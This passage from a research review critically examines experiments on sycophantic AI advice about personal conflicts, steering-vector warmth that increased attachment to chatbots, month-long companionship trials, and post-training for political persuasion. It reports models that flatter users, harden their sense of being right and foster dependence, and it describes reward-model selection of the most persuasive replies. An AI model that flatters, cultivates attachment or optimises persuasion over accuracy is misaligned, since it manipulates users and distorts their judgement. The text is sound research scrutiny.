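
Another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. All of them had experienced something "very similar" to one of four examples, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. The researchers turned away about half of the people they recruited because they had no such experience. The system prompt told GPT-4o to regard the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and to stay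 polite and empathic in both cases.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after an approving response than after a critical one, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome and scale | Scenarios, tone also varied (804 people) | Scenarios, stated source also varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right (1–7) | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
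| Willingness to repair (1–7) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Intention to use it again (1–7) | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
| Trust in its ability (0–7) | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in its integrity (0–7) | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |

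All of these differences are statistically significant, but the live chats changed people's judgement much less than the scenarios did. In the scenario study that varied the tone, people's average rating of their own behaviour rose from about 3.3 to 5.3, crossing the midpoint between wrong and right. In the live chats it rose from about 4.2 to 5.2. Willingness to make amends fell from about 4.9 to 4.4 in the live chats, so people who had heard only approval were still slightly willing on average. The smaller effect makes sense because people who lived through a quarrel already have an opinion about it and know far more than they could learn from eight turns of chat.

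People in the scenario studies also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. Cheng and colleagues report that 75% of letter writers apologised or admitted fault after a critical response and 50% after an approving one. Writing a letter is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, but nobody sent the letters and the other person was fictional. People were also told to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so the letters partly restate the ratings.

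### Tone and labels

One of the scenario studies also varied the tone, with half the responses sounding like a close friend ("Hey there") and half neutral and machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The verdict had its effect in either tone, so making a model sound less friendly may not fix sycophancy.

The figures in the first column are for the neutral tone, but tone did affect trust. In the friendly tone, the approving response earned almost no more trust in its integrity than the critical one. Approval raised the intention to return by 0.83 points in the neutral tone, but by 0.54 points averaged over both tones. A warm manner may make criticism easier to accept or make praise look insincere, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, the finding that people trust a flatterer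 more is less general than the abstract suggests.

In the other scenario study, the researchers told people that the response came from either an AI or another person. People trusted the supposed human's integrity 1.09 points more, but the verdict influenced their judgement about equally in both cases. A label reminding users that they are talking to an AI would therefore probably not protect them from its flattery.

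### What was the approving model compared with?

The live-chat study compared a model that approved of users' behaviour with one that told them they had behaved unacceptably, so the effect of 1.03 points combines the influence of approval and disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group. They left it out because people often took neutral responses as approval.

The sycophantic model resembled an ordinary assistant of 2025, while no major company sold anything like the critical model. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from the live study up to each turn and had them write the next response. Both approved of users' actions about as often as the sycophantic model did, although each was continuing a conversation that an experimental model had begun. The experiment measures how far people's judgement follows the verdict they hear, but not how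 far assistants have already moved people from the opinion they would have formed alone.

There is some evidence that criticism caused part of the earlier effect. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral model. The sycophantic model did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because people can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more. But if approval alone strongly distorted how people see a conflict, we would expect some sign of it in this study.

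### Three weeks of agreeable advice

Ibrahim and colleagues, who include two researchers from the earlier study, also ran the longer trial. They recruited 1,400 American adults, representative of the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants given a model had 12 conversations over three weeks, of 7 to 20 turns each. They chose from 16 topics about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement was most likely to do harm. The model had no memory of earlier sessions.

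A system prompt made the sycophantic version agree with people and support their views. The neutral version's prompt gave no instructions about whether to agree. Because language models tend to agree with users anyway, the researchers passed each neutral response through the model again to remove validating language. The challenging version used the neutral prompt plus a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions.

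The next table compares the sycophantic model with the neutral one. Its last two rows come from a separate experiment in which 592 people each had just one conversation. Positive values of d mean higher scores with the sycophantic model.

| Outcome | Length of study | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | Three weeks | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | Three weeks | −0.20 | 0.022 |
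| Time spent with other people | Three weeks | −0.03 | 0.72 |
| Feeling understood by other people | Three weeks | −0.08 | 0.30 |
| Intellectual humility | Three weeks | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Three weeks | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Expected effort to be understood by a confidant | One conversation | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Feeling that one has talked about the problem enough | One conversation | 0.26 | 0.002 |

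Both groups were fairly satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic model and 5.70 with the neutral one. They also spent about the same amount of time with other people. The researchers had registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome. Of their four primary outcomes, only the inclination to ask the AI for advice differed significantly between the groups. Participants still preferred to ask friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic model.

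The effort result comes from the experiment with one conversation, not from the three-week trial, although the paper's full title ends with "over time". Participants also only predicted how much effort it would take to make a friend, partner or relative understand their problem. They didn't have that conversation, and it might have taken less effort than they expected.

The comparisons with the other groups are less informative. People who used the sycophantic model felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who used either of the other models. They were more certain of their views than people who used the challenging model, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one, which again suggests that disagreement lowers confidence more than agreement raises it. The sycophantic group did not differ from either of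 the others in emotional well-being.

The article's main text does not compare satisfaction in the sycophantic group with satisfaction among people who used no AI, so we can't tell whether the sycophantic model made people less satisfied or the neutral model made them more satisfied. The neutral model might have helped people get on better with their friends by setting out several points of view. A developer would prefer the neutral model in either case, but only the first explanation would mean that the sycophantic model did harm.

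Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic model raised people's standards. People felt less understood by the AI than by other people, by 0.56 points with the neutral model and 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but they did not randomise the gap itself. People who were already annoyed with their friends might have rated them as both less understanding and less satisfying.

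The effects also showed little sign of building up. The shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early and then persisted. Of the measures taken after each session, only feeling understood by the AI rose over the three weeks, and it rose faster with the sycophantic model. Twelve conversations may be too few to show a slow change in friendships, but they are enough to make a rapid decline unlikely for most people. However, 15.7% of those assigned to a model did not finish every session.

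### When flattery lowers trust

An older experiment found that sycophancy made people trust a model less. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever answer they proposed. Everyone had to consult the model on the first question and could choose whether to use it on the other two. With ordinary ChatGPT, 94% of participants consulted and followed the model on all three questions, compared with 58% of those with the sycophantic version.

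That version repeated people's own guesses, so following it and ignoring it usually led to the same answer. The difference therefore mostly reflects how many people chose to ask. Carro also rejected 70 submissions, 41% of the total, some because the customised model had answered accurately instead of agreeing. That could happen in only one group, so removing those participants weakens the comparison, though probably not enough to explain a 36-point gap.

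Among users of the sycophantic version, self-rated trust fell significantly only if Carro had shown them the correct answers. Many of those who never saw the answers still complained in writing that the model just agreed with them. These comments support Carro's conclusion that people distrust sycophancy itself, whether or not they learn that it misled them, but the ratings don't.

This result probably differs from the later ones for several reasons. Someone who asks when Napoleon died wants information they lack, so a model that repeats their guess doesn't help them. But people who describe a quarrel may want to feel understood as well as get advice, and approval can make them feel understood even when the advice is poor. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three versions of the model without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.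 They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than those who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

The comparison models differed too. Carro compared a flattering model with ChatGPT, which usually answered correctly, while Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering model with one that condemned the user. People could easily prefer ChatGPT to a flattering model and still prefer flattery to condemnation. Finally, Carro describes the agreement in her experiment as highly exaggerated, which made it hard to miss. No experiment has varied the type of question and the subtlety of the flattery together, so we don't know which of these differences matters most.

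### Do people notice?

Participants in the 2026 experiments found the sycophantic and the critical AI equally objective, which suggests that they could not tell when a model was being too agreeable (Stanford, 2026). The models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said users know that models flatter them, but not that this makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

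The preprint's evidence that participants saw the two models as equally objective is weak. Cheng and colleagues found that 7% of participants with the sycophantic model and 8% with the other described the AI as objective or unbiased in a short written reflection. Nobody had asked them about objectivity, and more than nine in ten didn't mention it, so these figures can't show that people were unable to tell the models apart.

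When asked directly, users can often tell that a model agrees with them a lot. At the end of the three-week trial, participants rated how much their model had validated and challenged them, and the ratings differed between the versions as the researchers had intended. People who tried the three versions in turn and chose the challenging one were also more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. These findings don't establish whether users can tell when a model's agreement is undeserved.

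Cheng and colleagues also found that approval influenced people more if they considered the adviser objective, and concluded that this belief makes sycophancy more harmful. Causation could also run the other way, because someone who has just accepted a verdict has a good reason to call its source objective. To settle this, researchers would have to vary how objective the adviser seems before people read the response.

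### Who decides that the user was wrong?

Calling these effects harmful assumes that the user should have felt less in the right. In the scenarios, that assumption rests on the verdicts of a Reddit forum, some of which are debatable. A reader could reasonably think that buying a teenager an expensive present is tactless, generous or both. The researchers also chose disputes on which GPT-4o and the forum disagreed, which probably favoured debatable cases.

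Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a July 2026 letter to *Science* (quoted by the blogger Simanaitis, 2026, in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*) that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they also flatter one another. Meng added that a less sycophantic model might seem less empathic and be less pleasant to use. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues concede that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the dispute because many users see AI as neutral, and they got similar results with crowdworkers in place of the forum. They leave open whether a comparison with friends would make the gap larger or smaller.

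That is a fair answer for the audit, but the live chats have a different problem that a better baseline would not solve. Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous conflicts in which a reasonable person could support either side, and nobody established who had been at fault. Some participants who became surer of themselves may therefore have been right, and some whom the critical model persuaded to apologise may have done nothing wrong. The live study does show that the model's verdict swayed people even though it was fixed before they typed anything. Such advice is bad whichever side it takes, because it doesn't depend on the facts of the conflict.

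### From a prompt to a training choice

In a letter also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng credits the experiments with establishing a causal link between "model alignment strategies and downstream human behavior". The link they establish is narrower in both its cause and its effect. In the scenario studies people read prepared text, and in the other experiments the researchers used instructions to make the models agreeable. None of the experiments compared two versions of a model that differed in training. The audit tested trained products, but not the checkpoints before and after a training step, so it can't show which step made them agreeable.

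The effect on users also depends on how much the model's behaviour changes. A prompt can switch a model from condemning nearly everyone to approving of nearly everyone, while a training step usually changes how often it does either. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 conversations, a retrained model approved of a user it would previously have condemned. If each of those 20 users felt 1.03 points more in the right on the seven-point scale, as in the live chats, the average over all 100 would rise by about 0.2 points. The actual rise would probably be smaller, because assistants seldom condemn anyone and usually give a neutral answer when they don't approve. The average can also hide a larger effect on those 20 users.

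The live study measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they went on to do. Someone who says in a survey that he should apologise to his sister may never ring her, while someone else may ring because he misses her, even though he feels entirely in the right. The study ended with a debriefing, in which the researchers told participants that the model's stance had nothing to do with their conduct. They owed participants that explanation, since half of them had just spent eight turns hearing that they were in the wrong. But the debriefing would also have undone much of the model's effect, so asking the same people a month later whether they had reconciled would have revealed little about that effect.

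## What does a model that seeks a relationship do over weeks of use?

One conversation with an approving model can change how people judge a quarrel, but attachment to a chatbot takes longer to develop. Kirk and colleagues therefore had 2,028 British adults talk to a warmer or colder version of the same model every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions lost much of their early appeal, but people who used them were sadder when the conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future.

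### How the researchers made the model warmer

Kirk and colleagues made the steering vector with a form of preference training. Three language models wrote 5,510 test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. Another model graded the cases, and the researchers kept the 89% that scored above 7 out of 10. They then split the longer conversations at each turn, which gave 16,141 pairs of replies.

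They then looked for a list of numbers, v, that would make the warm reply more likely when added to the model's activations and the cold reply more likely when subtracted. For each pair, the training program calculates

s(v) = log(P(warm) with v / P(warm) without v) − log(P(cold) with v / P(cold) without v)

The program randomly adds or subtracts v. It adjusts the numbers in v to increase log σ(0.1 × s(v)) when it adds v, and log σ(−0.1 × s(−v)) when it subtracts v. This is the DPO rule, except that the model's weights stay fixed and only v changes. The pairs also differ from a company's preference data because a written definition, rather than a rater's taste, determined which reply was the target.

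The researchers trained 32 vectors at different depths in two sizes of Llama. They chose one for layer 31 of Llama 3.1 70B because it best combined a large change in warmth with little loss of coherence. During a conversation, the software adds λv to that layer's activations, where v is the vector and λ is the strength. At λ = 0, the model is as Meta released it.

The calibration study tested steering strengths (λ) from −1.5 to +1.5. Participants rated the conversations on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Perceived warmth rose steadily with λ, and the text stayed coherent. The model did worse on standard tests of ability at ±1.5, so the trials used only strengths from −1 to +1, where most scores were within 2–5% of the unsteered model's.

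Kirk and colleagues also simulated users who asked the model, partway through a chat, to act more like a close friend or more like a tool. At a steering strength of ±1.5, the model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. When only a prompt set the model's warmth, the score moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points. The unsteered Llama (λ = 0) was about as easy to shift as the prompted models, so the main analysis leaves it out and compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

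### Four weeks of conversations

About 400 people were assigned to each of the five strengths. They talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes on each of 20 weekdays, rated it every time and answered a longer questionnaire on Fridays. The researchers also randomised the topic of conversation and the model's memory. Half the participants chose from a list of personal topics, such as health, careers and relationships, and the other half debated UK policy with a model that argued for it. Separately, half had a model that remembered earlier chats.

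The table compares the two warm strengths with the two cold ones, averaged over topic and memory. The last column gives the 95% interval or a p-value adjusted for multiple tests.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | 95% interval or p |
|---|---|---|
| *Points on a 0–100 scale* | | |
| Engaging | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| Likeable | +5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| Helpful | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.53 | 1.37 to 3.69 |
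| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.04 | p < 0.001 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 | p < 0.001 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.71 | p = 0.042 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 | p = 0.040 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 | 11.67 to 17.28 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.01 | p < 0.001 |
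| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.93 | p < 0.001 |
| *Standard deviations* | | |
| Emotional health | −0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

### An appeal that fades

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of warmth, as ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. The rest came from people getting used to the cold versions and liking them more, as ratings of those versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points.

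A company that collected preference data for fine-tuning after only one conversation would have overestimated the warm versions' month-end advantage in engagement almost threefold. People still found the warm versions more engaging at the end, so the company would have been right to prefer them on that measure. But it might have accepted too large a drawback, such as a loss of accuracy, for an advantage that mostly disappears. Helpfulness ratings didn't have this problem, because the warm and cold versions scored about the same throughout.

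Appeal peaked at a warmth strength of about +0.5 and was lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They suggest that users may be put off when a program claims lived experience or displays too much emotion. The calibration study makes it less likely that appeal fell because the warmest version wrote worse text.

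### Attachment at the end of the month

Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Their agreement rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all versions. It rose faster with the warm versions, and the reported trend implies that the gap between the warm and cold versions widened by nearly 3 points from the first week to the last.

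Most of the overall rise came in the final week. On the first three Fridays, people knew the conversations would start again on Monday, but on the fourth they were about to lose the model. The higher score that week may reflect this bigger loss rather than an attachment that had been growing all month. The comparison between the warm and cold models is more reliable, because both groups lost their model on the same schedule.

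Other signs of closeness didn't grow. People felt less understood by the AI each week, by 1.70 points overall and somewhat more with the warm versions. Their views of the AI as a friend or a tool mostly formed in the first week and then stayed the same. On average, even people with a warm version placed it nearer to a tool. Attachment, future demand and the view of the AI as a friend all peaked at about +0.5, as appeal did.

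The researchers also measured attachment through what participants did, rather than what they said about their feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Participants earned nothing extra for staying, yet 44% said goodbye. These people had also reported much more sadness (65.6 points, compared with 35.9 among the rest), so the choice seems to reflect attachment. But the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly, partly because many people with the coldest version said goodbye too. About 16% of those people felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% at the other strengths. The only behavioural measure of attachment therefore gives little support to the difference found in the questionnaires.

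The topic of conversation mattered as much as the model's manner, and sometimes more. Talking about personal matters instead of policy raised reliance on the AI by 8.61 points, about three times the effect of warmth. It also raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.50 points. Outside the trial, users choose their own topics, and a warmer model might lead them to raise more personal ones. The trial couldn't measure that effect because the researchers assigned the topics.

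### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may feel compelled to play long after it has stopped being fun. The trial used ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was as a proxy for liking, and the Friday question about sadness as a proxy for wanting.

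That question measures wanting imperfectly. People can be sad that a holiday is over without feeling compelled to book another, and the final-week problem affects this measure directly. The intention to seek AI companionship is closer to wanting in the ordinary sense. It was higher with the warm versions, but the researchers measured it only at the beginning and end, so they couldn't use it to follow individuals from week to week.

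The study fitted one straight line to each person's liking over time and another to their wanting, then classified the person by whether each line rose or fell.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% ("aligned engagement") | 13.8% ("satiation") |
| Liking fell | 23.0% ("dependency") | 18.1% ("aligned disengagement") |

The main classification uses only whether a person's liking and wanting rose or fell, so a person could enter the dependency group with a slight rise in wanting and a slight fall in liking, even if both stayed low. The 23% of participants in that group were not dependent in any clinical sense. The table also doesn't show that wanting tended to rise in the same people whose liking fell. Wanting rose for about 68% of participants and liking fell for about 41%. If the two had been unrelated, about 28% would have landed in the group by chance, which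 is more than the 23% who did.

Warmth made the pattern more common. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed it, a difference of about four percentage points. The p-value was 0.025 in a one-sided test for an increase. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

A less worrying explanation could also account for much of this difference. Liking fell on average with the warm versions and rose with the cold ones, so more people with a warm version would end up in the bottom row of the table even if warmth had no effect on wanting. Some of the "additional" dependency may reflect the fading novelty of the warm versions and the growing appeal of the cold ones.

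The evidence is stronger for people who had personal conversations with a warm model, which is probably closer to how people use AI companions. Compared with people who debated policy with a cold version, one additional person in 11 showed the pattern (p = 0.002, also one-sided). But the two groups differed in both topic and model, so a developer can't tell from this comparison how much of the risk would disappear if the model became less warm.

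### No average change in health

Participants completed established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The intervals around the effects of warmth are narrow enough to exclude an average difference, in either direction, of more than 0.05 standard deviations in emotional health or 0.10 in social health. This is good evidence that warmth made little difference on average over a month of use by the general population.

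The trial doesn't rule out harm to a few people. If a warm model lowered the emotional health of 2% of users by a full standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, well inside the interval. The researchers recruited a general sample and didn't design the trial to study people in crisis.

People who talked about personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations, interval 0.01 to 0.11) than people who debated policy. To find out whether the personal conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with participants in their second trial, who had talked to the AI only once. The policy group's emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations better than that of the single-conversation group, and the personal group's was about the same. Kirk and colleagues take this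 as a sign that people who had personal conversations missed a benefit they could have had from something else. The printed interval for the 0.09 difference is 0.08 to 0.25, which is so lopsided that one of the three numbers is probably a misprint.

Warm versions also left people in a slightly better mood than cold versions did. This advantage shrank over the month too, and the brief improvements in mood didn't lead to better emotional health.

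### Was it the month that mattered?

Kirk and colleagues argue from the single-conversation trial that repeated contact produces some of these effects. The trial's 1,506 participants had one session of 30 to 40 minutes, then answered a follow-up survey after a month without the AI. At follow-up, the warm versions had no significant effect on the intention to seek AI companionship (+1.29 points) or on the belief that AI is really conscious (+0.88). Among people who used the AI daily for a month, the effects were 5.83 and 4.93 points.

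The researchers randomised the versions within each trial, but not who entered which trial. People willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may differ from people willing to do it once, even if both come from the same recruitment pool. The comparisons between warm and cold within each trial avoid this problem, but their timing differs. People in the daily trial answered these questions on the day of their last conversation, while the others answered a month after theirs. The effect of a single conversation may have worn off by then, and the effects of twenty may wear off too. To separate repetition from recency, the researchers would have to question the daily group again after a month without the AI.

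Both groups did the goodbye task straight after a conversation, so timing did not differ between them. Kirk and colleagues write that people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session, but their figure of 2.02 is an odds ratio. Since 44% said goodbye after a month, it implies that about 28% did so after one session, so people were roughly 1.6 times as likely to say goodbye after a month. The difference is still clear, although self-selection into the two trials could explain part of it.

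### From the trial to a real assistant

The warm and cold versions had average strengths of +0.75 and −0.75, but no company is choosing between two models that far apart. A developer starting from the median 2025 model, at +0.28 (0.22 to 0.39), would probably change the strength by a few tenths. The pattern of results held when Kirk and colleagues compared only −0.5 with +0.5, but that gap is still wide, and the ordinary assistant is in the middle of it.

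That median model's position is still informative, because the effects peaked near +0.5. Kirk and colleagues write that current models are closest to the strength with the greatest impact, but their estimate of +0.28 is only slightly closer to +0.5 than to zero, and the interval includes values closer to zero. They are more convincing in their broader concern that a company that tunes warmth to please people in a first conversation will tend to end up at about +0.5, which is also where people became most attached.

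The vector also pushes the model in the same direction in every reply, whereas a trained assistant may be warm with someone who is grieving and brisk with someone who wants a spreadsheet formula. Users of a real product can often get a different tone by asking for it, so people who dislike warmth may avoid some of its effects.

Steering also increased sycophancy, so people with a warm version probably had a more agreeable model too, and some of their attachment may have come from the agreement. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sycophantic model also made people feel more understood, although its prompt mentioned only agreement and support. To separate the effects of the two traits, researchers would need a model that is warm but willing to disagree.

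### ChatGPT for 28 days

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a trial a few months earlier with a commercial product, ChatGPT running GPT-4o. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who used it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly gave each person ordinary text chat, a voice prompted to be neutral and professional, or a voice prompted to be more emotionally engaging. They also assigned people to personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic, which made nine groups.

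The neutral and engaging voices are the nearest equivalent to the cold and warm versions of Llama. People assigned to the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. At the end of the month, both voice groups scored slightly lower than the text group on loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, with regression coefficients from −0.03 to −0.11 on four- or five-point scales. The coefficient for dependence was −0.11 with the engaging voice and −0.07 with the neutral one, so this trial gives no sign that a more engaging manner made people more dependent.

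Two features of the analysis weaken that conclusion. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day, but the assigned version itself affected how long they used it. If an engaging voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, the adjustment removes part of the effect a developer would want to know about, which the policy effect would include. The researchers also first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, according to a companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). Adjusting for those scores removes most of any effect the chatbot had in the first week, which is when people in the steering-vector trial decided whether the AI was a friend.

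Phang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people, but only 981 completed the study. More people may have left some groups than others because they disliked their assigned version. The platform also gave the researchers no way to stop participants with a voice version from using text, so the contrast between voice and text was smaller than intended.

In the trial's better-known findings, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialised less and showed more dependence and problematic use, even after adjustment for their earlier scores. These are correlations, because the trial didn't assign people to heavy use. People who socialised less at the start also tended to use the chatbot more, and some may have turned to it because their month was going badly. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation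 between people.

The tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most included more people from the group with the engaging voice and no set topic than from any other group. Among participants who could choose their own topics, those with the engaging voice were also more likely to make small talk. An engaging manner may therefore affect a small number of people by drawing them into long, casual conversations. The trial had about 109 people in each of its nine groups, which was too few to establish whether such conversations left those people worse off.

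### Five days with a model that knows the user

A model might become a companion by getting to know the user, as well as by being warm. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 992 people, who talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations. Another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their personality, hobbies and life events. The third group's model received no information about them.

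People noticed the personalisation, but neither kind changed how close they felt to the model or how fast that closeness grew. Perceived closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session in all three groups, or about 0.6 points from the first session to the last, on a measure that averaged 4.2. People in all groups also came to see the model as more competent and useful. The finding on closeness agrees with the steering-vector trial, where memory had no effect on how engaging or likeable people found the AI and moved their view of it only 3 points towards "friend".

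The number of personal details in people's messages rose over the week in every group, and it rose faster with personalisation, when the model remembered earlier chats. The overall difference in the number of details narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.052). People in the personalised group did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the others did, so they may not have noticed that they were revealing more.

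In the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the third group to take the model's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. But on the first day, the model had no earlier conversations to remember in the group with memory. Its prompt already contained instructions on how to personalise, as they note in a footnote, and those instructions are a likelier cause.

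The researchers also asked how comfortable people felt seeking advice from friends, acquaintances and experts. They report that this comfort declined over the five days among people whose model had memory or had no information about them, but not among those whose model had the questionnaire profile. They suggest that a model with a profile seems more like a machine and so is less likely to replace a friend. This is speculative, since the difference was significant for experts but not quite for friends. The study also had no group that thought about difficult relationships for five days without an AI, so the decline might have come from doing that.

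### Where the three trials agree

| | Kirk and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four weeks, weekdays only | 28 days | Five days |
| What the researchers randomised | Warmth, topic, memory | Voice or text, manner, topic | Source of personal information |
| Did not finish | About 1 in 10 | About 6 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |
| Effect of a warmer or more personal model on attachment | Higher on most measures | No increase in dependence | No increase in closeness |
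| Effect on loneliness or social health | None found | Slightly less loneliness with either voice than with text | Not measured |
| Randomised group without AI | No | No | No |

In both month-long trials, a warmer or more engaging manner did not make people lonelier on average. Personal conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health in one trial and made them slightly lonelier in the other. Fang and colleagues found less dependence among people who had personal conversations than among those who chose their own topics, while Kirk and colleagues found more reliance among people who had personal conversations than among those who debated policy. These results could both be right because the comparison groups are so different.

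The trials also suggest that using a chatbot changes people's attitudes whichever version they have. After five days, participants in the personalisation trial found it more acceptable for people to seek care and friendship from chatbots, whether or not their own chatbot was personalised. They also felt closer to the chatbot over those five days, whereas participants in the steering-vector trial felt less and less understood over four weeks. Closeness may grow at first and then fade, or the results may differ because the trials used different models and questions. To find out, a trial would need to measure the same thing daily for a month or more.

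None of the three studies can show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. In the 28-day trial, for example, participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, which the researchers say could be due to holidays or the season. Longer studies exist, but they did not assign people at random. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that lonely people tended to turn to chatbots for company, and that doing so may have made them lonelier over time.

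## How much can post-training change a model's power to persuade?

Research on political persuasion has compared models before and after a training step, which the trials of flattery and warmth didn't do because they set the model's manner with prompts or a steering vector. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained models to change people's minds, randomly assigned people to models, and measured their opinions before and after the conversations. The better of the two training methods made two Llama models about a third more persuasive but slightly less accurate.

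### How the study measured persuasion

The University of Oxford's announcement of the results, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), reports nearly 77,000 participants, but this counts some people more than once. The study's three experiments, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025, involved 42,357 different people, all adults in the UK.

Each participant received a position on a political issue, from a balanced set of 707 covering subjects such as housing, immigration and public-sector pay. They answered three questions rating their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. Most then talked to a model instructed to argue for the position. They had to stay for two turns to be paid and could continue for up to ten. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they answered the same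 three questions.

The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation, adjusted for everyone's initial agreement. An effect of 8 means people ended up 8 points closer to the model's position, on average, than they would have without the conversation.

The 19 models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. All of them, including the comparison models, had a prompt telling them to persuade, so the gains from training came on top of that instruction.

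### Training on what had worked

The researchers used tens of thousands of conversations from the first experiment as training data, each with a measurement of how much the person's opinion changed afterward. For SFT, they trained the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations.

The other method used a reward model:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations that people had had with GPT-4o, together with the change of opinion that followed each one.
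2. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to predict that change from the conversation so far.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scored them, and the software sent the participant the one with the highest score.

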